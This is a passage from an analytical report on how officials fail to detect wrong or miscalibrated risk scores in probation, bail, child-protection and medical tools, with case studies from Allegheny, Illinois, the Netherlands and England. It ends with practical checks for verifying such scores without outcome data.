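Confidence is also a poor guide, even when an official feels sure that she would recognise a bad score. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Figures from the training school indicated that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

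Experiments have more directly tested how delayed feedback affects learning, though on a much smaller scale. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people learned to sort items into categories. Those given immediate feedback were right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for those given it later. The gap probably understates the harm, because the researchers excluded participants who failed to reach a learning criterion, and 17 of these had deferred feedback while only three had immediate feedback. But a delay within a laboratory task is very different from a two-year delay, and sorting items is not the same as learning how often people reoffend.

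Memory is likely to distort the count further. An official hears mostly about people who come back with a new conviction or appear in the newspaper. Of the 30 people she scores at 20% in a year, six return if the score is right and three if the true risk is 10%. To notice the shortfall, she would have to remember how many people with that score never came back.

Some indirect evidence suggests that vivid information carries extra weight. *Communicating Violence Risk* describes an earlier finding that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100" such patients would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely". The suggested explanation was that frequencies are easier to picture. One shocking reoffence may similarly outweigh dozens of uneventful cases in an official's mind, but the finding concerns decisions about patients, not memory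 of past cases.

### Faults that do show in the scores

Without knowing any outcomes, an official can spot some faults, such as a risk above 100% or below zero. If a tool prints several percentages, the official can also compare them. The risk of a violent offence can't exceed the risk of an offence of any kind, and a two-year risk can't be lower than the one-year risk for the same event. The specimen Dutch printout passes both of these checks.

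Contradictory scores are another sign of a defect. Two people whose files agree on almost everything should get similar scores, unless the remaining difference matters a great deal. The Dutch software, for example, scored the man in the worked example lower after a year in detention than after none, when he should have scored higher. A probation worker could have noticed this only if she had seen two such men close together and known that the detained one should score higher. Some jumps are legitimate. If a formula uses age bands, for example, a person's score can change on his birthday.

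Scores can also be too high for any plausible base rate. If 5% of a population has the outcome, at most 5.6% of people can have a risk of 90% or more, because that many people at 90% would already account for every outcome. For a calibrated score and any level of risk t,

share of people with a score of at least t ≤ base rate / t

If a fifth of the files showed a risk of 90% for an event that rare, an official could tell within weeks that something was wrong. Child-protection staff in Illinois received implausibly high scores of this kind. The official needs to know the base rate at least roughly, and the check catches only large faults. In the second office 11.25% of people reoffend, so up to 20% of people there could have a risk of 55% or more. The tool gives that score to 10% of people, so it passes the check even though all its scores are twice as high as they should be.

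## Studies of whether people notice a wrong score

An official can't work out a tool's calibration from one file, but she may distrust a score that conflicts with what she knows about the family or defendant. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how often this happens in real cases. Their findings are the best evidence in favour of human review.

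### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about possible child neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a social worker to the family, or to screen it out. Since August 2016 the worker has also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version used more than 100 facts about each child to estimate two risks over the next two years: that a judge would place the child in care if the county investigated, and that someone would report the child again if it didn't.

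The software turned each risk into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score of any child in the report. Each score covered a twentieth of cases, ranked by risk, so the score was a rank, not a percentage. A placement score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, although a worker could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

Some scores were wrong. The tool queried the county's databases while the worker was handling the report, and some queries returned zeros where the records contained other values. A child with several earlier reports could therefore be scored as if they had none.

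De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both the displayed score and the one the tool should have produced. Their main sample runs to December 2017 and contains 11,802 reports, with 27,575 entries for individual children. They left out reports that the law requires the county to investigate and families already under investigation, because workers had no decision to make in those cases. Most displayed scores were correct or close to it.

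Workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the rest. Workers screened in around 30% of families with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct score was that low.

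Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Over most of the range, they treated overestimated families much like families with a correct score. At the top of the range, they screened in 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges that found a different asymmetry. When human errors had made a recommended sentence wrong, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow those that were too low for violent offences.

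### What the workers could see

The call workers could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the county's records on the family, including the child-welfare history that the tool was misreading. They typically spent 30 to 60 minutes on a report. Before the tool existed, they had made these decisions from the records alone. The tool showed them only the score, not the facts that went into it.

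So the fault was in the inputs, and the workers had the correct inputs. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12. That is correct for the first family, but the second family's score should be 18, because the software has missed three earlier reports. A worker who opens the second family's records finds those reports and is more likely to send someone to visit the family. She would do this even if she had never looked at the score. The gap between 60% and 30% therefore shows that workers used information the software had missed, but not that they noticed anything wrong with the score.

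The workers did take the tool into account. Before its launch, they screened in 58% of the reports that a correct calculation would have flagged, and afterwards they screened in 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the increase to the tool.

Among families who should have had a flag, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This is surprising, because if workers were paying attention to the score, a very low one should have reassured at least some of them. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers calculated the correct scores afterwards, from records that had sometimes changed, for instance because the county had identified a different adult as the perpetrator. Investigating the families that workers screened in also added information to their records. If some of it raised the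 recalculated scores, the tool would appear to have underestimated those families, and the workers would appear more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did, which is plausible, but they don't measure the two effects separately.

The "correct" score in this study is only the score the tool would have displayed with the right inputs. Nobody checked it against the outcomes of all the families. The visiting social workers' decisions provide a partial check, but only for families a call worker had already chosen to investigate.

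### How the Allegheny fault came to light

De-Arteaga and colleagues write only that the fault "was discovered" some time after the tool went live. They don't say who found it or mention a worker reporting it. They say workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the tool's inputs, which suggests that the workers hadn't. This evidence isn't conclusive. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the experience of call screeners and supervisors "highlighted some issues", as did two outside evaluations, so a worker may have complained about the fault.

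The Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that the county confirmed the tool had sometimes displayed wrong scores, some too high and some too low, for more than two years. The first version was in use for about 27 months, so the fault may have been present for most of that time.

Just before the launch, researchers checked that the county's data warehouse and their own software gave the same scores for the same historical records. But the zeros came from queries in live use, which a test on historical records may never have run. After the launch, managers reviewed monthly quality reports, and the county later gave workers a way to report scores that seemed wrong or surprising.

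Such a reporting function is useful because an override alone is weak evidence that a score is wrong. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), workers and supervisors accepted 61% of mandatory flags between December 2016 and November 2018 and overruled the other 39%, so overrides were a normal part of the job. In the sample that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, workers overruled 34 of every 100 flags in general and 43 of every 100 mistaken ones. A worker who handled 20 mistaken flags would have overruled about two more than she would in 20 typical flags, a difference that neither she nor her supervisor could be expected to notice.

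### When the stated confidence is wrong by ten points

In Allegheny the errors affected only some families. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the other kind of fault, an overall shift, in a much less serious setting. Participants recruited online judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI system's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer.

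In an experiment with 126 participants, the AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its stated confidence averaged 70% for a third of them, which was calibrated, 60% for another third, and 80% for the rest. After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants had to say whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI (28.6%) answered correctly, as did 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI (26.2%). Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group.

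Most participants judged the AI's confidence to be about right, and they had little reason to think otherwise, because ten photographs provide very little evidence about a ten-point gap. Even a participant who knew every city would have seen the overconfident AI get seven answers right when its percentages implied eight. An AI that really was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in about a third of such sets of ten.

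The wrong percentages still affected people's decisions in the 30 photographs that followed. People accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. In both cases, they gained less from the AI's help than people who used a calibrated AI.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new participants. Before the practice photographs, participants read a message that correctly described the AI as underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident and explained the term. They also learned whether each practice answer was right and how accurate the AI had been overall.

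| AI's average confidence | Told? | Recognised the fault | Adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 28.6% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | – | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26.2% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76.2% | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | – | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 73.8% | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

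About three quarters now gave the right answer. The rest got it wrong shortly after reading it and ticking a box to confirm that they had understood. Knowing about the fault didn't help. People with the overconfident AI went from taking its advice too often to taking it too seldom, and their accuracy hardly changed. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its percentages, although the answers were as good as before and they could have corrected the percentages by subtracting ten points from each.

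If an agency finds that its risk score is inflated and only warns its staff, officials might similarly disregard a ranking that is still sound. This is a guess based on a photo quiz in which the participants were not professionals and had nothing at stake. The quiz also used confidence percentages, which describe the AI's own answer rather than a person's future. Li and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when the stakes are high.

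In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to align participants' confidence in their own income predictions with their accuracy. Participants then rejected less of an AI's correct advice, but they accepted as much of its wrong advice as before.

### Whether judges' overrides improve on the score

If officials are good at recognising wrong scores, their overrides should make decisions more accurate on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. They receive a report with risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation and background on the defendant, and usually decide before a hearing that lasts less than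 five minutes.

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one. To see whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a rule that released the same share of defendants but chose those with the lowest scores. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, the rule released the 83% with the lowest scores. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it.

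Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the rule. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the rule, apparently because they made good use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. This suggests that one memorable failure can distort how an official judges risk in later cases.

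The study is designed to measure how well judges rank defendants by risk, not whether they would notice a wrong level of risk. A judge who suspected that the scores were too high across the board would release more people, but the researchers would compare her with a rule that also released more people, so her suspicion would not count in her favor even if it were correct. The tool in this city was also reasonably good, and the authorities had tested it locally and updated it several times. A judge's failure to improve on a sound score does not show that she would miss a defective one.

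Laboratory experiments on pretrial decisions have much the same limitation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, summarises a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. Participants who saw an algorithm's predictions judged defendants more accurately than those who did not, but they remained clearly less accurate than the algorithm. The predictions reduced false alarms about both black and white defendants, though their effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. Participants could have departed from the algorithm only when it was wrong, but on the whole their departures made their judgments less accurate.

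In another experiment in the review, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Feedback also seems to matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that lay people did relatively well in a well-known comparison with an algorithm when they learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and considerably worse in studies without that feedback. Officials who use risk scores also work without it.

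The first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions didn't differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. From this and other field studies, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. If judges give every score little weight, a faulty one would presumably do limited damage, but that wouldn't show that they had noticed the fault.

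### Automation bias, anchoring and self-protection

Automation bias is the usual explanation for why people fail to catch a computer's mistakes. Researchers divide it into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. For example, a call worker might screen out a neglected child because the score is only 3. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as by sending an investigator to a family because of a flag that the file contradicts.

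Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in these settings there is a fact, such as whether an engine is on fire, that an attentive person could find out in time. Researchers studying predictions of behaviour have more often found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people trust a system too little after seeing it err. The judges who overrode more than half of all detention recommendations were very unlikely to be deferring to the computer by habit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance in the court studies, and they cite evidence from sentencing that the influence of a tool's recommendations declined over time.

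Anchoring is harder to dismiss, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found it in judges. Suppose a probation worker would put a man's risk at 22% without seeing a score. A faulty tool displays 40%, and she settles on 31%, halfway between the two. With cut-offs of 30% and 50%, her own estimate would have been "low", but her revised estimate and the tool's score are both "medium". The agency therefore records an agreement, and its statistics don't show that she corrected half of the tool's error. Some of the 78% agreement in Dutch probation may have arisen this way.

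People may also follow a score because it protects them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. The results suggest that judges may risk less blame for a release that goes wrong if the tool had recommended it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterward. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. In both studies, judges could have privately doubted the score and still found it safer to follow.

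These three explanations concern how people use a score they could, in principle, recognise as wrong. They aren't needed to explain why someone doesn't notice that every score is ten points too high. Li's participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so anchoring had little chance to affect their first judgments, but most still missed the fault.

### Does human oversight give false assurance?

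*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known case against relying on human review. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for such review. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment when the algorithm produces a particular result, which is close to what this report calls case review.

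Green first argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He cites research on automation bias, experiments like his own with Chen, and studies of judges who made decisions worse by overriding recommendations. In one of his examples, London police officers judged a live facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. This example bears more directly on calibration than most of his evidence, because the officers misjudged how far they could trust the system in general.

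Green also argues that if reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring review makes a defective tool look safe. Agencies then adopt it with less scrutiny, and when something goes wrong, the official who signed the decision is blamed. Green therefore wants agencies to justify a tool, and any human review of it, before they use it.

Green uses Allegheny County as an example. He quotes the county's claim that its tool has few if any unintended ill effects "given workers' willingness to use their own discretion". The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues supports relying on discretion, because the workers did use it and many of their decisions were better as a result. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people in the process can guard against harm from wrong scores. Green gives their study half a sentence, granting that staff overrode many errors, and counters with another study in which an algorithm's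 errors made experts' judgments worse. Both findings can be true, since experts can correct some of a tool's errors and still do worse than they would have without those errors.

He discusses the Allegheny result only briefly and gives it too little weight. The workers were professionals making real decisions, and they handled wrong scores better than the first step of his argument would lead one to expect. How much this weakens his argument depends on what "reliably" means. Workers still screened in 57 of every 100 families whom the tool had flagged by mistake, so a policy that relied on them to stop such mistakes would have failed more often than not.

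The Allegheny case does not weaken the second step. Workers corrected individual decisions, but the fault that made the corrections necessary stayed in the software, apparently for more than two years. Their good judgment may even have helped hide the fault, since people have no reason to complain about a wrong score when it leads to a sensible decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues are right that review can limit the harm a defective tool does to individual families, but Green is also right that an agency can't take this as a sign that the tool works.

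Whether review can limit the harm depends on the kind of defect. Suppose the software in the invented office, which has ten officials, loses the earlier convictions of 50 people and scores their risk at 10% instead of 35%. Each official meets five of these people a year and might well correct three of the scores, since each person's file contradicts the score. If the defect is instead that every score is twice the true risk, nothing in the files contradicts the scores.

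The uniform fault overstates the year's expected reconvictions by 112.5, which is nine times the scattered fault's understatement of 12.5. An official has a reasonable chance of catching only the scattered fault. Even with that fault, she would see three odd scores in 100 files and might attribute them to chance or bad data entry.

Most of the Dutch errors were uniform. The software had the right facts about each person but applied the wrong formula, so rechecking the facts, as the Allegheny workers could, would only have confirmed them.

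### Settings that the studies leave out

None of these studies tested whether experienced officials would report a uniformly shifted risk score. Part of the reason, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, is that it would be unethical to deliberately feed wrong scores into real child-protection decisions, so researchers depend on accidents like the one in Allegheny. An agency could run the test as a training exercise on closed files, but the same researchers warn that people may treat a hypothetical case more casually than a real report of abuse.

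The Allegheny workers also had advantages that officials elsewhere may lack. They had learned the job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who arrived later would do as well. A probation worker trained in 2024 may never have assessed anyone without a score. Many officials also have only minutes for each case, or see only the information in the tool's report.

The court research comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers only a few tools. It concerns bail and sentencing far more than community supervision, where an official may know a person for years. Nearly all the experiments used percentages or clear recommendations. Li and colleagues leave confidence expressed in words or categories for further research, so we can't tell from their results how people would respond to a label like "medium" that no longer matches the actual risk.

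## Checks that need no outcome data

An agency can check a risk score for many defects on the day it installs the tool, two years before it can know who has reoffended. Some of these checks take an afternoon. Others need access to records, a suitable published statistic, or a few figures every month.

### Recomputing scores from the published formula

The easiest check is to calculate a few dozen scores independently, in a spreadsheet or another program, and compare them with the software's scores. Whoever does the calculation should work from the publication that describes the score, because someone working from the software's code may copy any mistake in it. The check can use invented people.

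Which people a tester invents matters more than how many. Suppose she tests the Dutch software with a man who does not misuse drugs and whose weights add up to zero (again leaving out the weight for length of detention). If he has spent three months in detention, the swapped formulas and the faulty six-month rule cancel out, and the software and the spreadsheet both give 54.3%. A tester who tried only this case would have concluded that the software worked. If he has spent no time in detention, the software gives 54.3% and the spreadsheet 42.9%. After a year in detention, the two figures are reversed. None of these three cases reveals the wrong weight for drug misuse, because he doesn't misuse drugs.

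The test cases should therefore use every answer to every question at least once. They should also take the software down every branch, meaning every place where it chooses between two rules. This takes fewer cases than one might expect. Thirteen questions with three possible answers each can be combined in 3^13, or 1,594,323, ways. But if the formula only adds up weights, the tester can start with one reference person and change one answer at a time:

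1 + 13 × 2 = 27 cases

If the software scores the reference person correctly and each change moves the score by the right amount, all the weights are right. If a tool has separate formulas for people in and out of detention, the tester has to run the set of test people once for each formula. She should add people just below and just above each cut-off, such as one with five months and 29 days in detention and one with exactly six months. A few people with many risk factors would show whether the software also adds correctly at the extremes. She also has to check every percentage the tool prints, because the Dutch drug weight was wrong only in the prediction of any new offence.

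Real files picked at random are a poor substitute. If a fault affects a share q of all people, the probability that n random files miss it entirely is

(1 − q)^n

If a risk score gives the wrong weight to a characteristic that one person in 100 has, a review of 100 random files will miss the error 37% of the time, because none of the files will be for someone with that characteristic. Officials can find the error every time by scoring an invented person who has it.

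The two sets of scores should agree to the last printed digit. Even a difference of a point or two is too large to accept, because the wrong drug weight alone changed the score of the man with three months' detention by less than two points. Arithmetic has no sampling error, so any difference beyond rounding means that either the software or the spreadsheet is wrong.

### Tracing inputs from the record to the tool

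A tester types an invented person's facts into the tool, but a real person's facts often come from a database, and errors can enter during the transfer. Such errors affected British family doctors who used QRISK2, the formula for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, inside SystmOne, a medical-records system from the software company TPP.

SystmOne could fill in the calculator automatically from the patient's record. Medical records store diagnoses as codes, but QRISK2 used Read 2 codes and SystmOne used CTV3, so the software needed a table to match the two. According to TPP's explanation in Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some clinical codes were already missing before the company integrated the tool, and errors in the matching table made the problem worse. Presumably, if the table lacked the code for a patient's diagnosis, the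 formula treated the patient as not having the condition.

*In full*, a letter from David Geddes of NHS England to the affected practices, says the unreliable scores were those that SystmOne had calculated from the record, going back to 2009. A doctor who cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details got the right score, and so did anyone who used the online version. Because the formula and arithmetic were correct, recomputing scores for invented patients would have found nothing wrong.

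TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. In his letter, Geddes writes that the company itself identified the errors in April 2016, but neither he nor the medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), explains how. TPP may have had doubts earlier. In Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, representatives of family doctors recall pop-up warnings about the calculator for some months before TPP switched it off. On 29 April practices received lists of patients whose scores might be wrong. The lists went back only to October 2015, although TPP later acknowledged that some of the problems dated from 2009. TPP disabled the calculator in May on the regulator's orders and had a repaired version by 9 June.

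None of these accounts mentions a doctor who spotted the fault from a patient's score, although doctors had used the calculator for up to seven years with the full record at hand. The errors may have been too small to notice. Geddes writes that early tests suggested that the average error was fairly small and that the main danger was to patients whose score fell on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. For statins, the threshold was a risk of 20% until 2014 and 10% after that. A score of 9% instead of 11% would look unremarkable, but the patient might miss out on a statin.

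To measure how large the errors were, someone would have to run the old and new matching tables on the same record as it stood on the same day. Comparing each patient's old score with the new one doesn't isolate the fault, because the patients had grown older in the meantime and some had started treatment.

The repair was quick, but the reviews took much longer. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017) gave practices until the end of October 2017 to finish them. Practices could claim £6.50 per affected patient from money that TPP provided, or about £1.75 million if they claimed for all 270,000.

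An agency can trace inputs by taking a person's record, writing down by hand what the tool should receive for each question, and comparing this with what it did receive. This only works if the software logs its inputs. The agency should choose records by code rather than at random. If 30 codes all count as "heart disease", it needs a patient's record for each one, including the rare ones.

She can also compare totals, which takes one database query per input. If the records show 240 people who misuse drugs and the tool has received a "yes" for only 180 of them, the software has left out 60. But totals can match by accident if the software leaves some people out and wrongly includes as many others, so she still has to read some records. The comparison should use live scores, because a test on historical records can miss faults like the false zeros in Allegheny County.

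Typing in every value by hand would avoid the matching table, and at least one supplier has chosen this route. According to *QRISK3 calculator*, a help page about QRISK2's successor, Ardens decided for safety reasons not to build a calculator that draws on the record, and it refers doctors to the online one. It also warns them about human error when they look up and enter the values. Tracing carries the same risk, so when a hand-calculated score differs from the software's, someone should first reread the record in case the tracer made the mistake.

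After the repair, Geddes described the SystmOne calculator as "validated for use". In this report's terms it had only been verified, since nobody can validate a ten-year prediction within two months. Tracing shows only that the tool receives what is in the record, so it won't reveal a conviction the courts never entered or a diagnosis the doctor never made.

### Comparing the predictions with a known base rate

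If a score is a probability, the scores of a whole caseload add up to a prediction of how many people will have the outcome:

expected number of outcomes = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

The invented office scores 400 people at 10%, 300 at 20%, 200 at 35% and 100 at 55%, so it should expect 225 reconvictions among 1,000 people, or 22.5%. If published statistics show that about 11% of similar people are reconvicted within two years, the office has good reason to suspect that its scores are about twice too high. This check uses outcomes already recorded for other people, so the office doesn't have to wait for its own.

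This sum would have raised serious doubts in Illinois. The state's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and the company Mindshare Technology. It gave every child named in an abuse allegation to the department's hotline a score from 1 to 100. DCFS publicly described the score as the child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years. *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding, from the department's internal data, that more than 4,100 children had a probability of 90% or more, and 369 of them had 100%.

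Read as probabilities, these scores imply at least 4,100 × 0.9 = 3,690 deaths or serious injuries. Using 100% instead of 90% for the 369 children who scored 100% raises the figure to about 3,727.

The available public counts cover deaths but not serious injuries. According to the AP, the department's inspector general counted 123 deaths in one fiscal year among children who had had contact with DCFS in the previous 12 months, including 24 homicides and 34 natural deaths. That was the most since fiscal 2005, when there were 139. Illinois Public Media's *Nearly 100 Children Who Were Watched By Illinois DCFS Died* gives a range of 84 to 113 deaths a year over ten years. Deaths from abuse or neglect are rarer. Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses* puts the statewide rate in 2016 at 2.16 per 100,000 children, or about 60 to 65 deaths a year if Illinois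 has about three million children.

The comparison most favourable to the tool assumes that every year was as bad as the worst, when 139 children died from any cause. The vendor analysed its cases over two years, so the children's two-year periods could span four years, which would mean 556 deaths at that rate. Even if all 556 children had been in the high-scoring group of 4,100, the scores would be accurate only if there had also been more than 3,100 serious injuries among the rest of the group.

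Death counts can't rule that out, because serious injuries are more common than deaths. But the scores would be right only if about nine in ten of these children, and all 369 with a score of 100%, came to serious harm. DCFS was able to make the proper comparison because its inspector general is notified of serious physical injuries as well as deaths in families with recent DCFS involvement, according to the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG annual report 2012*.

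Eckerd Connects replied that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and were never probabilities. It said the wording on the department's portal had been confusing, and that it corrected the wording after hearing about the problem. Eckerd also pointed out that DCFS had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied, and said it believed better data would have produced different results.

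Both replies may be true, but they answer different complaints. If a 95 means only "very similar to past victims", the mistake was to let caseworkers read it as a percentage. The number then has no calibration to check until someone counts how many children with a 95 come to harm, and the same was true of the label "medium". If the data were wrong, the scores were wrong even as measures of similarity, and tracing the inputs would have been the way to find out.

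Eckerd also objected that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the tool flagged too many children to be useful, but it doesn't show that the scores were accurate as probabilities. Even if no child with a lower score came to harm, the 3,690 deaths and injuries implied by the scores would be 2.5% of 150,000 cases, or about one in 40.

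Staff in Illinois did notice a problem, and the Tribune described caseworkers as alarmed and overwhelmed by the alerts. DCFS also complained that the tool had given little warning of several well-publicised deaths, including that of a 17-month-old girl whose family the department had investigated at least ten times. That complaint is about how the tool ranked cases, and a handful of deaths is weak evidence about ranking. DCFS dropped the tool in late 2017, after a pilot. Multiplying 4,100 by 0.9 would have cost nothing, whereas the pilot cost $366,000, according to *Predicting Harm, Managing Risk* (Shapiro and Snyder, 2025), a business-school case about the decision.

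### Why the totals should be split by group

An overall total can look right even when the totals for two groups are both badly wrong. The swapped Dutch formulas are the kind of fault that can go unnoticed for this reason, but the Netherlands has the statistics to detect it. The justice ministry's research centre measures reoffending every two years, with separate figures for people leaving prison and for people finishing a work sentence or supervision, according to the Dutch government's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026).

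EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of former prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people after a community sentence or supervision. The official 2019 figures were 47% for former prisoners and 34% for people whose supervision had ended. The table applies these rates to two groups of 1,000. The group sizes and scores are invented, and the "correct" scores average exactly the official rate.

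| Group | Official rate | Correct scores predict | Swapped scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 former prisoners | 47% | 470 | 340 |
| 1,000 people under supervision | 34% | 340 | 470 |
| Both together | 40.5% | 810 | 810 |

The swap does not change the overall total, but it makes each group's total wrong by 130. With 500 former prisoners and 1,500 people under supervision, the swap would raise the overall total from 745 to 875, and a manager might attribute the increase to a more difficult caseload. The differences would be less regular in a real swap, because the people in the two groups also have different characteristics. But if a tool predicts more reoffending after supervision than after prison, when official figures have long shown the opposite, someone should check the code.

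It is hard to find a base rate for the same kind of people and the same outcome. EenVandaag's 34% covers community sentences and supervision together, but a column in Welingelichte Kringen, *Cellen vol, recidive hoog*, gives 27% for people who finished a work sentence in 2022. The Dutch probation service also scores suspects, who belong to neither group. The rate can also depend on how reoffending is measured. The regular Dutch figures count only crime that comes to the prosecution service's attention, but the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Recidive-onderzoek* (2026), a letter to parliament, introduces research on measuring reoffending from police incidents instead.

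A small gap between the average score and the published rate could therefore come from the definitions alone. Gaps of 13 points in opposite directions for two groups would be much harder to explain this way. Some agencies also score only people a court is particularly worried about, so their average score should be higher than the published rate. Even an exact match establishes only mean calibration, the weakest kind, for each group the agency checks.

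### Watching for sudden changes

The checks so far test the tool at one moment, but a software update or database change can introduce a fault later. An agency can watch for this by recording a few figures every month, such as the average score, the share of people in each risk category, and how often each input is missing or zero. This takes more work than a single test because someone has to keep recording the figures and investigate unexpected changes.

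The figures vary by chance, so the agency has to know how much variation is normal. The invented office scores about 83 people a month, with an average of 22.5%. The standard deviation of the individual scores, a measure of their spread, is 14.2 points. For the average of 83 scores, the expected variation is

14.2 / √83 = 1.6 points

In about 19 months out of 20, the average will be within twice that distance of 22.5%, or roughly between 19% and 26%. If an update doubled every score, the average would rise to 45%, which officials would easily notice. The scattered fault from the previous section, in which the software loses the earlier convictions of 50 people a year, lowers the average by only 1.25 points, well within normal monthly variation.

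Counting missing inputs can reveal this smaller fault, depending on how the software stores them. Each month the software loses the convictions of about four people. If it records them as missing, the count rises from none to about four and someone can investigate. If it records a zero, as the Allegheny software did, the four can't be distinguished from real first offenders. An agency that buys a tool can require the software to record "no" and "unknown" differently.

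Checking many figures produces false alarms. If the office checks 20 figures a month, it makes 240 comparisons a year, and at the usual 5% threshold it can expect 12 alarms even when nothing is wrong. If it reacts only to differences of at least three times the expected variation, it can expect fewer than one false alarm a year, but it will miss more small faults.

A fault present from the first day causes no sudden change, so the Dutch errors would never have set off such an alarm. To catch them, the service would have needed to compare the first month's scores with another source, such as an independent spreadsheet that scored the same people. An alarm may also have an innocent cause. If the police start a campaign against shoplifting and more first offenders arrive, the average score should fall.

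### Estimating calibration without outcomes

Machine learning researchers have tried to estimate how well calibrated a system is in a new population before any outcomes are known. Every such method replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption. A common one is "label shift", which means that the base rate has changed but reoffenders and non-reoffenders each look the same as they did before. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* relies on this assumption, as does *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), a paper on estimating the new base rate.

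In the earlier example, half of last year's reoffenders misused drugs, as did a quarter of the others, and this year 325 of 1,000 people misuse drugs. If π is this year's unknown base rate, then under label shift

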